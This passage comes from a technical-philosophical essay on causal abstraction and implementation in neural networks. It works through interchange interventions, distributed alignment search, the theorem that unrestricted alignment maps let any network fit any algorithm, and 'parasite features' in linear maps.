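3. whenever someone sets some of the groups to activations that the mapping covers, the network ends up in a state that maps to the one the algorithm would reach after the matching change.

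The first clause is close to Chalmers's requirement of a separate region for each substate.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network by hand that meets this definition. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are 0 or 1. The first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄),
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

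If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two neurons is 1. The sum h₁ + h₂ is therefore the size of the difference between the first two items, and h₃ + h₄ is the same for the last two. The second layer compares these sums:

g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),
g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂),
g₃ = h₁ + h₂,
g₄ = h₃ + h₄.

The output is

y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄),

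and the network's answer is "agree" if y is 0 and "disagree" if y is positive.

g₁ and g₂ would be enough if the inputs were only 0 and 1. The other two neurons help with larger numbers. For example, if the first pair differs by 3 and the second by 1, neither pair matches, so the answer should be "agree", but g₁ + g₂ is 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the total negative. This correction fails only if one difference is more than 199 times the other.

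To match the network to the algorithm, we assign h₁ and h₂ to B₁, h₃ and h₄ to B₂, and y to C. B₁ is 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal, and B₂ is 1 if h₃ and h₄ are equal. We leave the second layer unassigned. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such matching consists of three steps: ignore some neurons, merge others into groups, and merge each group's many possible activations into a few values.

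### Swapping one comparison

An interchange intervention tests whether the network matches the algorithm. We run the network on one input, the base, but replace one group's activations with those from another input, the source. Then we make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

Take (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 1) as the source, and swap only the first comparison:

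| Run | First layer | Second layer | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | agree |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | agree |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | disagree |

In the algorithm, the swap changes B₁ from 1 to 0 and leaves B₂, the second comparison, at its base value of 1, even though the source had a different value. The algorithm's answer therefore also becomes "disagree". Both original runs gave "agree", so the new answer can't be a copy of either.

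The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted. For n inputs, a group G and its variable V, it is

(1/n²) × the sum over all b and s of [N(b, G from s) = A(b, V from s)],

where N is the network's answer, A is the algorithm's, and the bracket counts as 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. The hand-built network has 16 inputs and so 256 pairs of base and source. It scores 1 for either comparison, because y depends on the first layer only through h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. Swapping both comparisons from two different sources gives 4,096 combinations, and these all work too. For a larger hand-built network with three shapes, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues list 531,441 combinations of this kind. Nobody can go through every combination for a language model, so researchers test a sample.

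A score of 0.5 on this task means very little, because a swap with no effect would also score 0.5. The network would keep its base answer, which is correct whenever base and source have the same value of B₁, and that is half the time. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) therefore reports two scores, one for pairs where the swap should change the variable and one for pairs where it shouldn't. A swap with no effect would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

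The network can also depart from the algorithm in ways that interchange interventions can't reveal. Suppose someone sets h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which no input does. They are equal, so the mapping as stated gives B₁ = 1. But their sum is 2, so the network treats the first pair as different. If the last two items match, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network's answer is "disagree", whereas the algorithm gives "agree". The definition permits leaving the mapping undefined for activations that no input produces, which removes this conflict. The abstraction then covers every swap between real inputs, but not every possible intervention on the neurons.

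Within that limit, the two comparisons meet the definition of independence. All four pairs of values occur, h₁ and h₂ depend only on the first two items, and h₃ and h₄ depend only on the last two. The network combines the two comparisons only afterwards.

### A circuit without the second comparison

Geiger, Harding and Icard contrast the obvious algorithm with another circuit that gives the same answers and also has two inner variables, D₁ and D₂. Like B₁, D₁ is 1 if the first two items are the same. D₂ takes all four items as input and gives the final answer. The output C copies D₂, and nothing takes D₁ as input.

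No variable in this circuit stands for the second comparison, but D₁ and D₂ together determine it. If the first pair matches and the final answer is "agree", the second pair must match as well. In general, B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal:

| D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row has a different pair on the right, so we can reverse the recoding. A reversible recoding like this is called an alignment map. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a system if it is a constructive abstraction of the system after we recode it with an alignment map. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as the definition of implementation, relative to some class of permitted maps. If the class includes the recoding in the table, the second circuit implements the algorithm with two comparisons.

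"Setting" B₂ takes more work in the second circuit than in the obvious one, where we would just hold one wire at 1 or 0. We have to disconnect D₂ from the four items and make it copy D₁ to set B₂ to 1, or make it the opposite of D₁ to set B₂ to 0. Either way, we add a connection that the circuit didn't have. Setting B₁ is no simpler, since we have to change D₁ and rewire D₂ so that the second comparison stays the same.

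The earlier base, (1, 1, 0, 0), gives D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1, and the earlier source, (1, 0, 0, 1), gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1. To make a swap, we recode both, put the source's B₂ into the base, and recode back. The result is D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, so the circuit answers "disagree", as the algorithm predicts. The other swaps also give the predicted answers, so the circuit scores a perfect 1. But D₂ was 1 in both runs, so its new value of 0 came from the recoding.

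### Does it make two comparisons?

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that the second circuit does implement the algorithm. The right manipulations let us control either comparison without disturbing the other, and answer every question about what would have happened if one of them had been different. They accept that many people will feel the circuit doesn't really use this method, but they think this feeling is about what makes a good explanation. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by making two comparisons, we expect her to manage shapes and arrows as soon as she can tell whether two arrows point the same way. To handle arrows, the obvious circuit would need only a new way of working out B₂, while the second circuit would need a new rule for D₂ that covers all four items.

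The case against two comparisons seems stronger to me than that, or at least stronger than a difference in explanatory value.

Nothing in the circuit uses D₁ and D₂ together, since C depends on D₂ alone. Working out B₂ from them requires checking whether two bits are equal, which is exactly as much work as comparing the last two items directly, so whoever applies the mapping is computing B₂, as with the log of button presses.

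The circuit diagram treats D₂ as a single step, but what happens inside it also matters. When the items are 0s and 1s, the final answer is "agree" exactly when the number of 1s is even. D₂ could therefore count the 1s without comparing anything, or it could make two smaller comparisons and combine them with a third. The circuit would compare the last two items only in the second case. As drawn, it makes one comparison and computes the final answer separately.

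The recoded B₁ and B₂ satisfy the definition of independence, because all four pairs occur and each variable depends only on its own two items. The definition takes the mapping as given, so we need some other reason to reject this mapping.

One option is to permit only rotations, which turn the axes along which we measure the activations. If D₁ and D₂ are ordinary numbers, no rotation can reproduce the table. Putting the source's B₂ into the base must lower D₂ from 1 to 0, and so must putting the base's B₂ into the source. But along rotated axes, the two swaps change the activations by exactly opposite amounts, so if one lowers D₂, the other raises it.

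### Learning the rotation

Rotations are useful because trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. Suppose p and q are the differences within the first and second pairs, and one neuron holds (p + q)/√2 and another (p − q)/√2. Swapping only the first neuron changes both p and q. With the base and source above, it turns p = q = 0 into p = q = 1, so the answer stays "agree" when it should change. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers p and q, so we can swap either one separately. This is the same change of variables as describing Mallah's two particles by their sum and difference.

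In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method for learning it, called distributed alignment search:

1. Train a network on the task and freeze its weights.
2. Choose an algorithm to test, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions to give each variable.
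3. Start with any rotation of that layer's activations.
4. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable by the source's, rotate back, and let the later layers finish.
5. Work out the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, and measure how far the network's output is from it.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce this gap, and repeat with many other pairs.
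7. Calculate the interchange-intervention accuracy of the final rotation.

When a variable gets only one dimension, the swap in step 4 has a simple formula. If b and s are the activations from the base and the source, and a is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

b + ((s − b) · a) a.

This replaces the base's component along *a* with the source's and leaves everything orthogonal to *a* unchanged. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this one-dimensional version to study grammar.

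Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on the hierarchical equality task, with random lists of numbers as the items, until they made no mistakes. They then tested three algorithms, all of which solve the task. For a network with 16 neurons in each layer and eight dimensions for each variable, the accuracies were:

| Inner variables of the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
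| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First comparison only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first item | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Without a rotation, the best groups of neurons a brute-force search found in layer 1 scored only 0.60 for both comparisons. The closest whole-neuron match to the learned rotation scored 0.73. So the network seems to compute both comparisons in its first layer, but to spread each over many neurons.

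These figures are the best of three attempts and come from the same data that the method used to learn the rotation. Two variables with eight dimensions each also fill the whole layer, but two dimensions each were enough for 0.97, so the result doesn't depend on using every dimension.

A high score can be misleading about what a variable represents. The dimensions for "the first two items are the same" might store both items and leave the comparison to later layers. To check, the researchers looked for a second rotation, inside those dimensions, that would isolate the first item. It scored only 0.51, which suggests that the network had replaced the items with the result of the comparison. They also ran this check on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. There they had found a variable that seemed to represent whether one word implies another,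 as "dog" implies "animal", with an accuracy of 1.00. But the check showed that this variable could be separated almost perfectly into representations of the two individual words.

They also ran the search on random networks that couldn't do the task. It failed in small networks, but accuracy rose when the layers were far wider than the input. They conclude that the method can't create new behavior out of random structure, though the results from the small networks support this better than those from the wide ones.

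### What has changed since 2023

The original method requires someone to choose the number of dimensions, and trying every number is slow for a large layer. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation. The paper tested it on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The model was prompted to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. An algorithm that compares the price with each bound separately reached an interchange-intervention accuracy at least that high. Two alternative algorithms, one based on the midpoint between the bounds and one that treated the bounds as a single variable, peaked at about 72%.

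An algorithm with only the lower-bound comparison also scored well. This isn't evidence against the other comparison, because the simpler algorithm includes it in the final step. But a good score for one comparison doesn't show whether the network makes the other separately, so both need to be tested.

A score between chance and 1 is harder to interpret. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a language model to work out "(P and Q) or R" and found a place in it that matched the final answer with about 0.78 accuracy. They then sorted the inputs into two groups within which almost every swap worked. "P and Q" was always false in one group, so the answer there was R, and always true in the other. The match was imperfect because the hypothesis left out "P and Q" as a separate variable. When they searched again with it included, they found a nearly perfect match.

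Chang and colleagues returned to hierarchical equality with a method that doesn't need a rotation. It compares the effects of swapping each neuron with the effects of swapping each variable, picks the neurons that match best, and swaps those. Its accuracy was 0.993, against 0.997 for distributed alignment search, and it took about 4 seconds instead of 184. The accuracy is far higher than the 0.60 and 0.73 found for ordinary neurons in 2023, but the comparison isn't like for like, because this method does more than replace activations. It moves each neuron by its own multiple of the difference between base and source, which can push the neuron beyond its value in either run. A neuron can also serve both variables. The result is good evidence that we can control the comparisons through neurons, but not that each comparison has its own group of neurons. Chang and colleagues note that high accuracy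 alone doesn't establish a constructive abstraction.

Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of a network's activations, has performed well on language models. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that it was the best method for locating an algorithm's variables. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without supervision to break activations into many rarely active features, did no better than plain neurons. Chang and colleagues also found distributed alignment search the most accurate on a multiple-choice task, at 0.896, although it took more than eight hours.

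The search can also fail to find a match. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in two versions of a language model that did arithmetic with four-digit numbers. The method selected more than half of the layer's dimensions in each version, but on new problems the swaps gave the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one and 12.5% in the other. The models may not have a separate variable for the carry, or they may store it in another layer or in a form that no rotation can isolate. Wu and colleagues point out that a search can easily miss a match that exists.

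That last possibility is a reason to allow maps other than rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols with a direction for each symbol and a length for its position, which no rotation can separate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that nonlinear maps located variables significantly better than earlier methods in a shared task based on the MIB benchmark.

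But a more flexible map can also change the conclusion. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. With rotations, accuracy again fell in the later layers, but with nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in all three layers. The finding that the two comparisons are in the first layer therefore depends on which maps we permit. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it if the maps are unrestricted. Even maps slightly more flexible than rotations can produce misleading matches, according to *Parasite Features* (2026).

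## With an unrestricted mapping, any network fits any algorithm

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues, that any network which does a task matches any algorithm for it, allows every invertible alignment map and rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could put them in a numbered list. Sentences qualify, although there are infinitely many of them, and so do digital images.
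2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, the neurons come in the same order as the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
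5. The network does the task correctly.

A "match" here means that the network gives the predicted answer after every interchange intervention, including swaps made on top of earlier swaps. The theorem does not cover activations that no input or swap produces.

The second assumption is plausible even though many networks replace negative numbers with zero. The same paper proves that a transformer, the design behind most language models, satisfies it with probability 1 when its weights are random, if we treat all its numbers as exact. In a small trained network, 1,280,000 random inputs produced no two identical sets of activations.

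### How the proof works

For each layer that holds one of the algorithm's variables, the proof constructs a map. It starts with the activations from ordinary runs and recodes them so that each new coordinate identifies the layer's whole state by itself. This is possible because there are only countably many such states, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values.

The remaining states arise only from swaps. A swap combines coordinates from different runs, and since each coordinate identifies the run it came from, the combination never occurs without a swap. We can therefore choose which activations it stands for. We pick unused activations that make the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm would give after the swap. Some unused activations are always available because a small enough change to the activations doesn't change the output.

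A toy example is a network that decides whether two bits are the same. One of its layers has two neurons, h and k. The value of h is 1 if the bits are the same and −1 if they differ. The value of k identifies the input: 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1). The network outputs "same" if h is positive and "different" if h is negative, so the decision is already complete at this layer. The value of k has no effect on the output.

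Here are two algorithms for the task, each with one inner variable V:

- Copy: V is the first bit, and the answer is "same" if V equals the second bit.
- Both: V is 1 if both bits are 1, and the answer is "same" if V is 1 or if both bits are 0.

We recode the activations for input number n as (n, n) and assign the first coordinate to V. If we run the network on input (0, 0), which is number 1, but take V from input (1, 1), which is number 4, we get the code (4, 1), which no input produces. In the algorithm Copy, V is then 1 and the second bit is 0, so Copy's answer is "different". To fit Copy, we let (4, 1) stand for h = −1 and k = 41, where the 41 just keeps the states distinct. In the algorithm Both, V is also 1, so the answer is "same". To fit Both instead, we let (4, 1) stand for h = 1 and k = 41.

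| Base | Source of V | Coordinates after the swap | h, to fit Copy | h, to fit Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | −1 | −1 |

There are twelve swaps between different inputs. Filling in the map's entries for all twelve according to Copy gives the network an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1 for Copy, and filling them in according to Both gives it an accuracy of 1 for Both. We can do this without learning anything about how the network reaches its decision, because we get the entries by running the algorithm on every swap. The map therefore already contains the algorithm we are supposed to be looking for in the network.

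### A stronger argument than Putnam's

Putnam's rock matched a machine only on the run that actually happened. These maps give the correct result for every swap and assign each variable its own coordinate, so they meet versions of the two requirements meant to block Putnam's argument. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore treat the theorem as a stronger triviality argument. They think it applies to their own definition of implementation, and plausibly to all the earlier causal ones.

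The construction also resembles Chalmers's notebooks, in which every part keeps a copy of the whole system's state. The notebooks had to grow at every step, but a coordinate that is an exact real number can hold unlimited information. The proof doesn't strictly apply to a network running on real hardware, because actual computers round their numbers. A coordinate stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values, so it can't take a different value for each of a million inputs.

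The theorem has two other limits. First, each of these coordinates may depend on every neuron in its layer, whereas Chalmers asked for separate physical regions. The theorem no longer holds if each variable must have its own group of neurons, as in constructive abstraction. Second, it covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The result is still close to Putnam's claim that an object with inputs and outputs implements every machine whose outward behavior it shares, and that claim is largely true for neural networks with unrestricted maps.

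### Fitting networks that can't do the task

A map may exist even if no one can learn it from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps using reversible neural networks, in which every layer can be undone exactly. Adding or widening layers makes the map more flexible.

The first test used the hierarchical equality task and a small network with random weights. Such a network can't do the task, so it doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption. Even so, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy for the algorithm with two comparisons, on inputs not in the map's training data. This was the best of five attempts, and guessing would score about 50%.

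The results for language models were more extreme. The researchers tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The task was indirect object identification, in which a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, then Kristi gives something away, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two largest models learn the task, but with random weights, all four fitted the algorithm perfectly. The two smallest still fitted it after training, though less well, perhaps because their activations had bunched together in a few directions.

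Since an untrained model doesn't do the task, the map must supply most of the solution. The model only has to keep different sentences distinct and respond differently to different activations. The map can then compute who the giver is and select activations that produce the right name.

The exception was the "identity of the first item" algorithm for the hierarchical equality task, which copies the first item into its inner variable and does all the comparing afterwards. Its accuracy stayed near 50% under every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. A map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1,280,000 scored below 55% on its own training examples. This is probably because the trained network hardly distinguishes between inputs whose two comparisons come out the same. In its first layer, the closest pair of such inputs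 was about twenty times closer together than the closest pair whose comparisons came out differently. The identity of the first item is still there, but only in tiny differences that the map was too simple to separate.

Training also changes how flexible a map has to be to fit the network. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model starts to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, even when its weights were still random. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. A rotation's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. The small network showed a similar pattern on the equality task. Something inside the network does seem to change as it learns, but it shows up only in the scores of the simpler maps.

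### Two algorithms in one network

The Copy and Both example shows that one network can fit two algorithms that disagree about what a swap would do. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks for which they knew the right answer. The task uses three comparisons, p, q and r, each between a pair of items, and the output is yes if "(p and q) or (q and r)" is true. One algorithm first works out "p and q" and "q and r", then checks whether either is true. Another first works out "q" and "p or r", then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same output.

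The researchers trained a network to hold "p and q" and "q and r" in separate groups of neurons in its second layer. Without a nonlinear map, that algorithm fitted the layer perfectly, and its rival scored only about 0.75. With a nonlinear map, the difference almost disappeared. The results were similar when they trained another network to use the rival algorithm. The algorithm it hadn't been trained on scored about 0.65 without a nonlinear map, and both algorithms scored perfectly with one. So the nonlinear test can't show which algorithm a network uses, even when the network was trained to use a particular one.

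These fits don't show that each network runs two independent computations. If "p and q" is true, q must be true, so the inputs can't produce every combination of values for the two algorithms' variables, and free setting fails. The two fits also use different maps.

Requiring a single map that gives both algorithms their own coordinates doesn't help here, because two algorithms side by side are just one larger algorithm. This differs from Shagrir's three-level gates, where listing the parts of both computations together exposed the overlap. Suppose a network receives two unrelated questions at once and answers both. The theorem guarantees a map under which each question has its own algorithm, with its own coordinates, and swapping the variables of one never changes the answer to the other. All three parts of the definition of independence hold, even if the network looks up both answers in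 one big table. With unrestricted maps, finding that a network runs two independent computations shows only that it answers both questions.

### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The most common reply is to go back to rotations, or at least to linear maps. These are convenient, but Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out that a later part of a brain or network can easily use information that is linearly available. They list successes with linear maps in arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment, game playing and other tasks, and know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored nonlinearly. Some models place the days of the week around a circle, but a rotation can still isolate the plane containing the circle.

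Linearity is probably only an approximation, though. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that concepts often behave roughly like directions in a network's activations, but seldom perfectly. A rule that permits only rotations would also miss variables like those in the small recurrent networks mentioned earlier.

In the toy network, rotations exclude Copy for the same reason they excluded the circuit without a second comparison. Swapping V between (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have to lower h from 1 to below 0 in both directions.

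Allowing only rotations doesn't exclude Both. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one of the new coordinates is proportional to h + k, which is 5 for (1, 1) and at most 2 for the other inputs. Swapping that coordinate gives the predicted answer all twelve times. But the network never uses k, and no later step depends on whether both bits are 1. If we renumber the inputs so that k is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (0, 1), the network behaves just as before, but no rotation makes it fit Both. Under a rule that allows only rotations, whether a network fits an algorithm can therefore depend on the numbering of a value the network never uses. *Parasite Features* describes false matches of this kind in real language models.

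In the Pythia results, a rotation sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, which suggests that even a rotation can supply part of the solution. The theorem no longer applies when the maps must be linear, but a match could still come partly from the map rather than the network.

### Weighing accuracy against complexity

We could allow nonlinear maps but penalize them, preferring an algorithm that fits well under a simple map. This resembles Millhouse's proposal to judge physical implementations by the length of the mapping. The idea is attractive because the maps became less complex during Pythia's training, and because the failure of the "identity of the first item" algorithm shows that algorithms still differ in how hard they are to fit.

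The theory doesn't specify how to weigh an algorithm's score against the complexity of the map it needs. If one algorithm scores 0.95 with a rotation and another scores 1 with a two-layer map, the theory doesn't determine which the network runs. Interpretability researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a variable off a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself instead of reading it off. Researchers proposed several ways to measure or limit a probe's power, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the matter. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think the Pythia results favor linear representations, but admit that they can't formalize this intuition.

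### Comparing with untrained networks

An easier precaution is to try the same map on a network with random weights. If the map fits that network equally well, its fit to the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The eight-layer map on Pythia fails this check, while rotations pass.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about a type of map than as a test of an algorithm. A network that runs the algorithm can still fail the check, because the map may be powerful enough to fit both the trained and untrained versions. Passing doesn't show which algorithm a trained network uses either, because the rival algorithms in the three-comparison task use the same information. The two smallest Pythia models also fitted better before training than after, so the untrained control isn't always a lower bound.

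*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the problem by not learning a mapping. It simplifies a network into a smaller causal model whose variables are some of the network's own activations, and it fixes in advance how the network's states and interventions correspond to the model's. The mapping therefore can't make an untrained network score well. However, a variable spread over many neurons won't appear as a single variable in the smaller model.

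### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The map in the proof is like a table with an entry for every possible swap, so it gives no guidance about inputs its maker left out. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting. A natural requirement is that a map learned on some inputs should also work on others.

How well a map works on new inputs can depend on how different they are from the ones it learned from. The map for the untrained small network scored over 80% on new inputs, but these were random lists of the same kind as the ones in its training data. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the test used entirely different names, none of the maps tried worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and a rotation did reasonably well.

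This seems to me the best of the four replies, because it separated the trained model from the untrained one without forbidding nonlinear maps.

It is unclear whether testing on unfamiliar inputs can also distinguish between two algorithms for the same trained network. In the task with three comparisons, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on new inputs of the familiar kind, and the researchers didn't try a different kind. The two algorithms give the same answer to every input, so the network's ordinary outputs can't distinguish between them. One would have to learn a map for each algorithm, then check which algorithm's swaps still produce the predicted outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

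### Implementations that explain little

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion because the map specifies how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They accept the circuit without a second comparison for the same reason. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for this kind of control, though often one that nobody could carry out.

They again argue that such a mapping lacks explanatory value. They doubt that we could ask for more than such a mapping if we cared only about one network's behavior on a fixed list of inputs. But we usually see a small sample of what a system does, want to know how it will change with further training, and have only a vague idea of the task's boundaries. An algorithm helps with these questions only if the network can represent new inputs with the same variables, and an artificial mapping gives no reason to expect that. They cite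 work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency. They also think that the right class of maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

The recipe does give control over the toy network, but the control is odd. To "set V" under Copy, we work out Copy's answer and write it into h. We could do the same with any other algorithm's answer, or with one we chose without using an algorithm. In the hand-built network from the previous section, by contrast, we change one comparison and the network's later layers work out the consequences. This is a difference in what the network does, so it seems wrong to treat it purely as a difference between good and bad explanations.

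This position also makes counting computations uninformative. If a network that answers two questions always implements two independent algorithms, then anyone who wants to know whether it works out the two answers separately has to ask something else, such as which mapping predicts its behavior on new inputs or after more training. Researchers can study that question, but the concept of implementation no longer helps much in answering it.

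### Maps that don't mix blocks

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) looks for a restriction less arbitrary than linearity. It starts from a representation already divided into blocks of coordinates, one for each variable of the algorithm, and identifies which invertible maps preserve this arrangement. A map preserves it if each variable still depends on one block and setting the block still means fixing it at a value. Such a map may recode each block in any way, including nonlinearly, and then move coordinates to new places, as long as we keep track of where each block went. Every other map breaks the arrangement for at least one algorithm.

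Their example of a forbidden map takes two bits (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂). Setting the first coordinate to 0 means holding x₁ at 0 before the recoding, but copying x₂ into x₁ afterwards. We needed the same sort of rewiring to "set" the second comparison in the circuit that lacked one. On this approach, such mappings are faulty because they mix blocks, and nonlinearity by itself is harmless.

The rule gives a sensible result on the toy network if h and k are separate blocks. Swapping k alone never changes the answer, and swapping h alone produces the source's answer, so neither Copy nor Both fits. But the rule only specifies how to change a description once we have the blocks. In a trained network, finding the blocks is most of the problem, and Zaghw and colleagues take them as given. A map outside the permitted class can also preserve a particular algorithm by chance.

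*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations through linear maps that never enlarge the difference between two states. Extending such a limit to nonlinear maps might be useful, because it would stop a map from relying on differences as tiny as those that carry the first item's identity. It would still leave some choices open, and the paper notes that the map between a given pair of models is not unique.

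A third proposal changes the test instead of the maps. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) introduces an error measure that also intervenes on the variables an explanation leaves out, which should have no effect if the explanation is right. This should catch many careless explanations, but swapping values between runs on real inputs wouldn't catch the maps in the proof. Suppose an algorithm's variables in some layer determine the answer. Replacing the leftover coordinates of one run with those of another gives the same state as putting the first run's variables into the second run, and the proof guarantees that this state produces the first run's answer. The leftover coordinates therefore appear to have no effect. To expose the map, we would have to set them to values that no input produces, which the theorem doesn't cover.

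## Tests that accept false or conflicting decompositions

Even when researchers allow only rotations or slightly more flexible linear maps, their tests can join two unrelated processes into one or accept many conflicting accounts of the same network.

### Joining two unrelated processes

*Parasite Features* begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Suppose we add a neuron that is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if the subject is a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs don't change. But an alignment map can merge the new neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number. If we then swap the merged variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman, the verb changes, as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs.

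The paper calls such a merged variable a parasite feature. The feature combines two directions in a layer's activations. The discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups, here by gender. The steering direction changes the output if someone pushes the activations far enough along it. When the model runs normally, the discriminative direction has no influence on the steering direction.

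A hypothetical network that adds two-digit numbers correctly shows how the merging works. One of its layers has two neurons, d and s, in addition to those that do the adding. Neuron d is about 1 when adding the units digits produces a carry and about −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses d. Neuron s stays close to 0 on every problem. If s is pushed above 1.5, the later layers write the answer as if there had been a carry, and if it is pushed below −1.5, they write it as if there had been none.

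Swapping d by itself does nothing because no later layer reads it, and swapping s by itself does nothing because it hardly varies. Now recode the two neurons as

u = d,
v = s − d,

and match u to the algorithm's carry. The recoding is invertible, since d = u and s = u + v. When we take u from the source and keep v from the base, s changes by as much as d does. Suppose (d, s) is (1.1, 0.1) for 27 + 64, (1.0, 0.0) for 35 + 48 and (−1.0, −0.1) for 18 + 11:

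| Base | Source of u | (d, s) after the swap | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | (−1.0, −2.0) | 81 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | (1.1, 2.0) | 39 |
| 27 + 64 | 35 + 48 | (1.0, 0.0) | 91 |

An algorithm with a carry variable predicts all three answers and the results of the other swaps among these problems. The interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore 1, although the network never uses d to compute anything and the link between d and s is in the recoding.

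The theorem in *Parasite Features* says when a linear map of this kind must exist. Its conditions are:

1. There is a steering direction with some threshold t. Beyond t the network gives one kind of output, and beyond −t it gives the other.
2. There is a discriminative direction with some margin m. One group of inputs lies above m and the other below −m.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and

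gap ÷ spread > (largest s + t) ÷ 2m.

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any input's s and a threshold, "spread" is the largest difference in d within a group, and "largest s" is the largest absolute value of s. In the example, t is 1.5 and we can take m to be 0.9. The gap is 1.4 and the spread is 0.1, so the left side is 14 and the right side is about 0.89.

When the two directions are at right angles, these two numbers limit how much the map may amplify a difference in d before adding it to s. If the factor is below 0.89, a swap between groups might not push s past the threshold, while above 14 even a swap within a group might. The example uses a factor of 1. For swaps within a group, the proof shows only that the output doesn't change, so the network must also do the task correctly without a swap.

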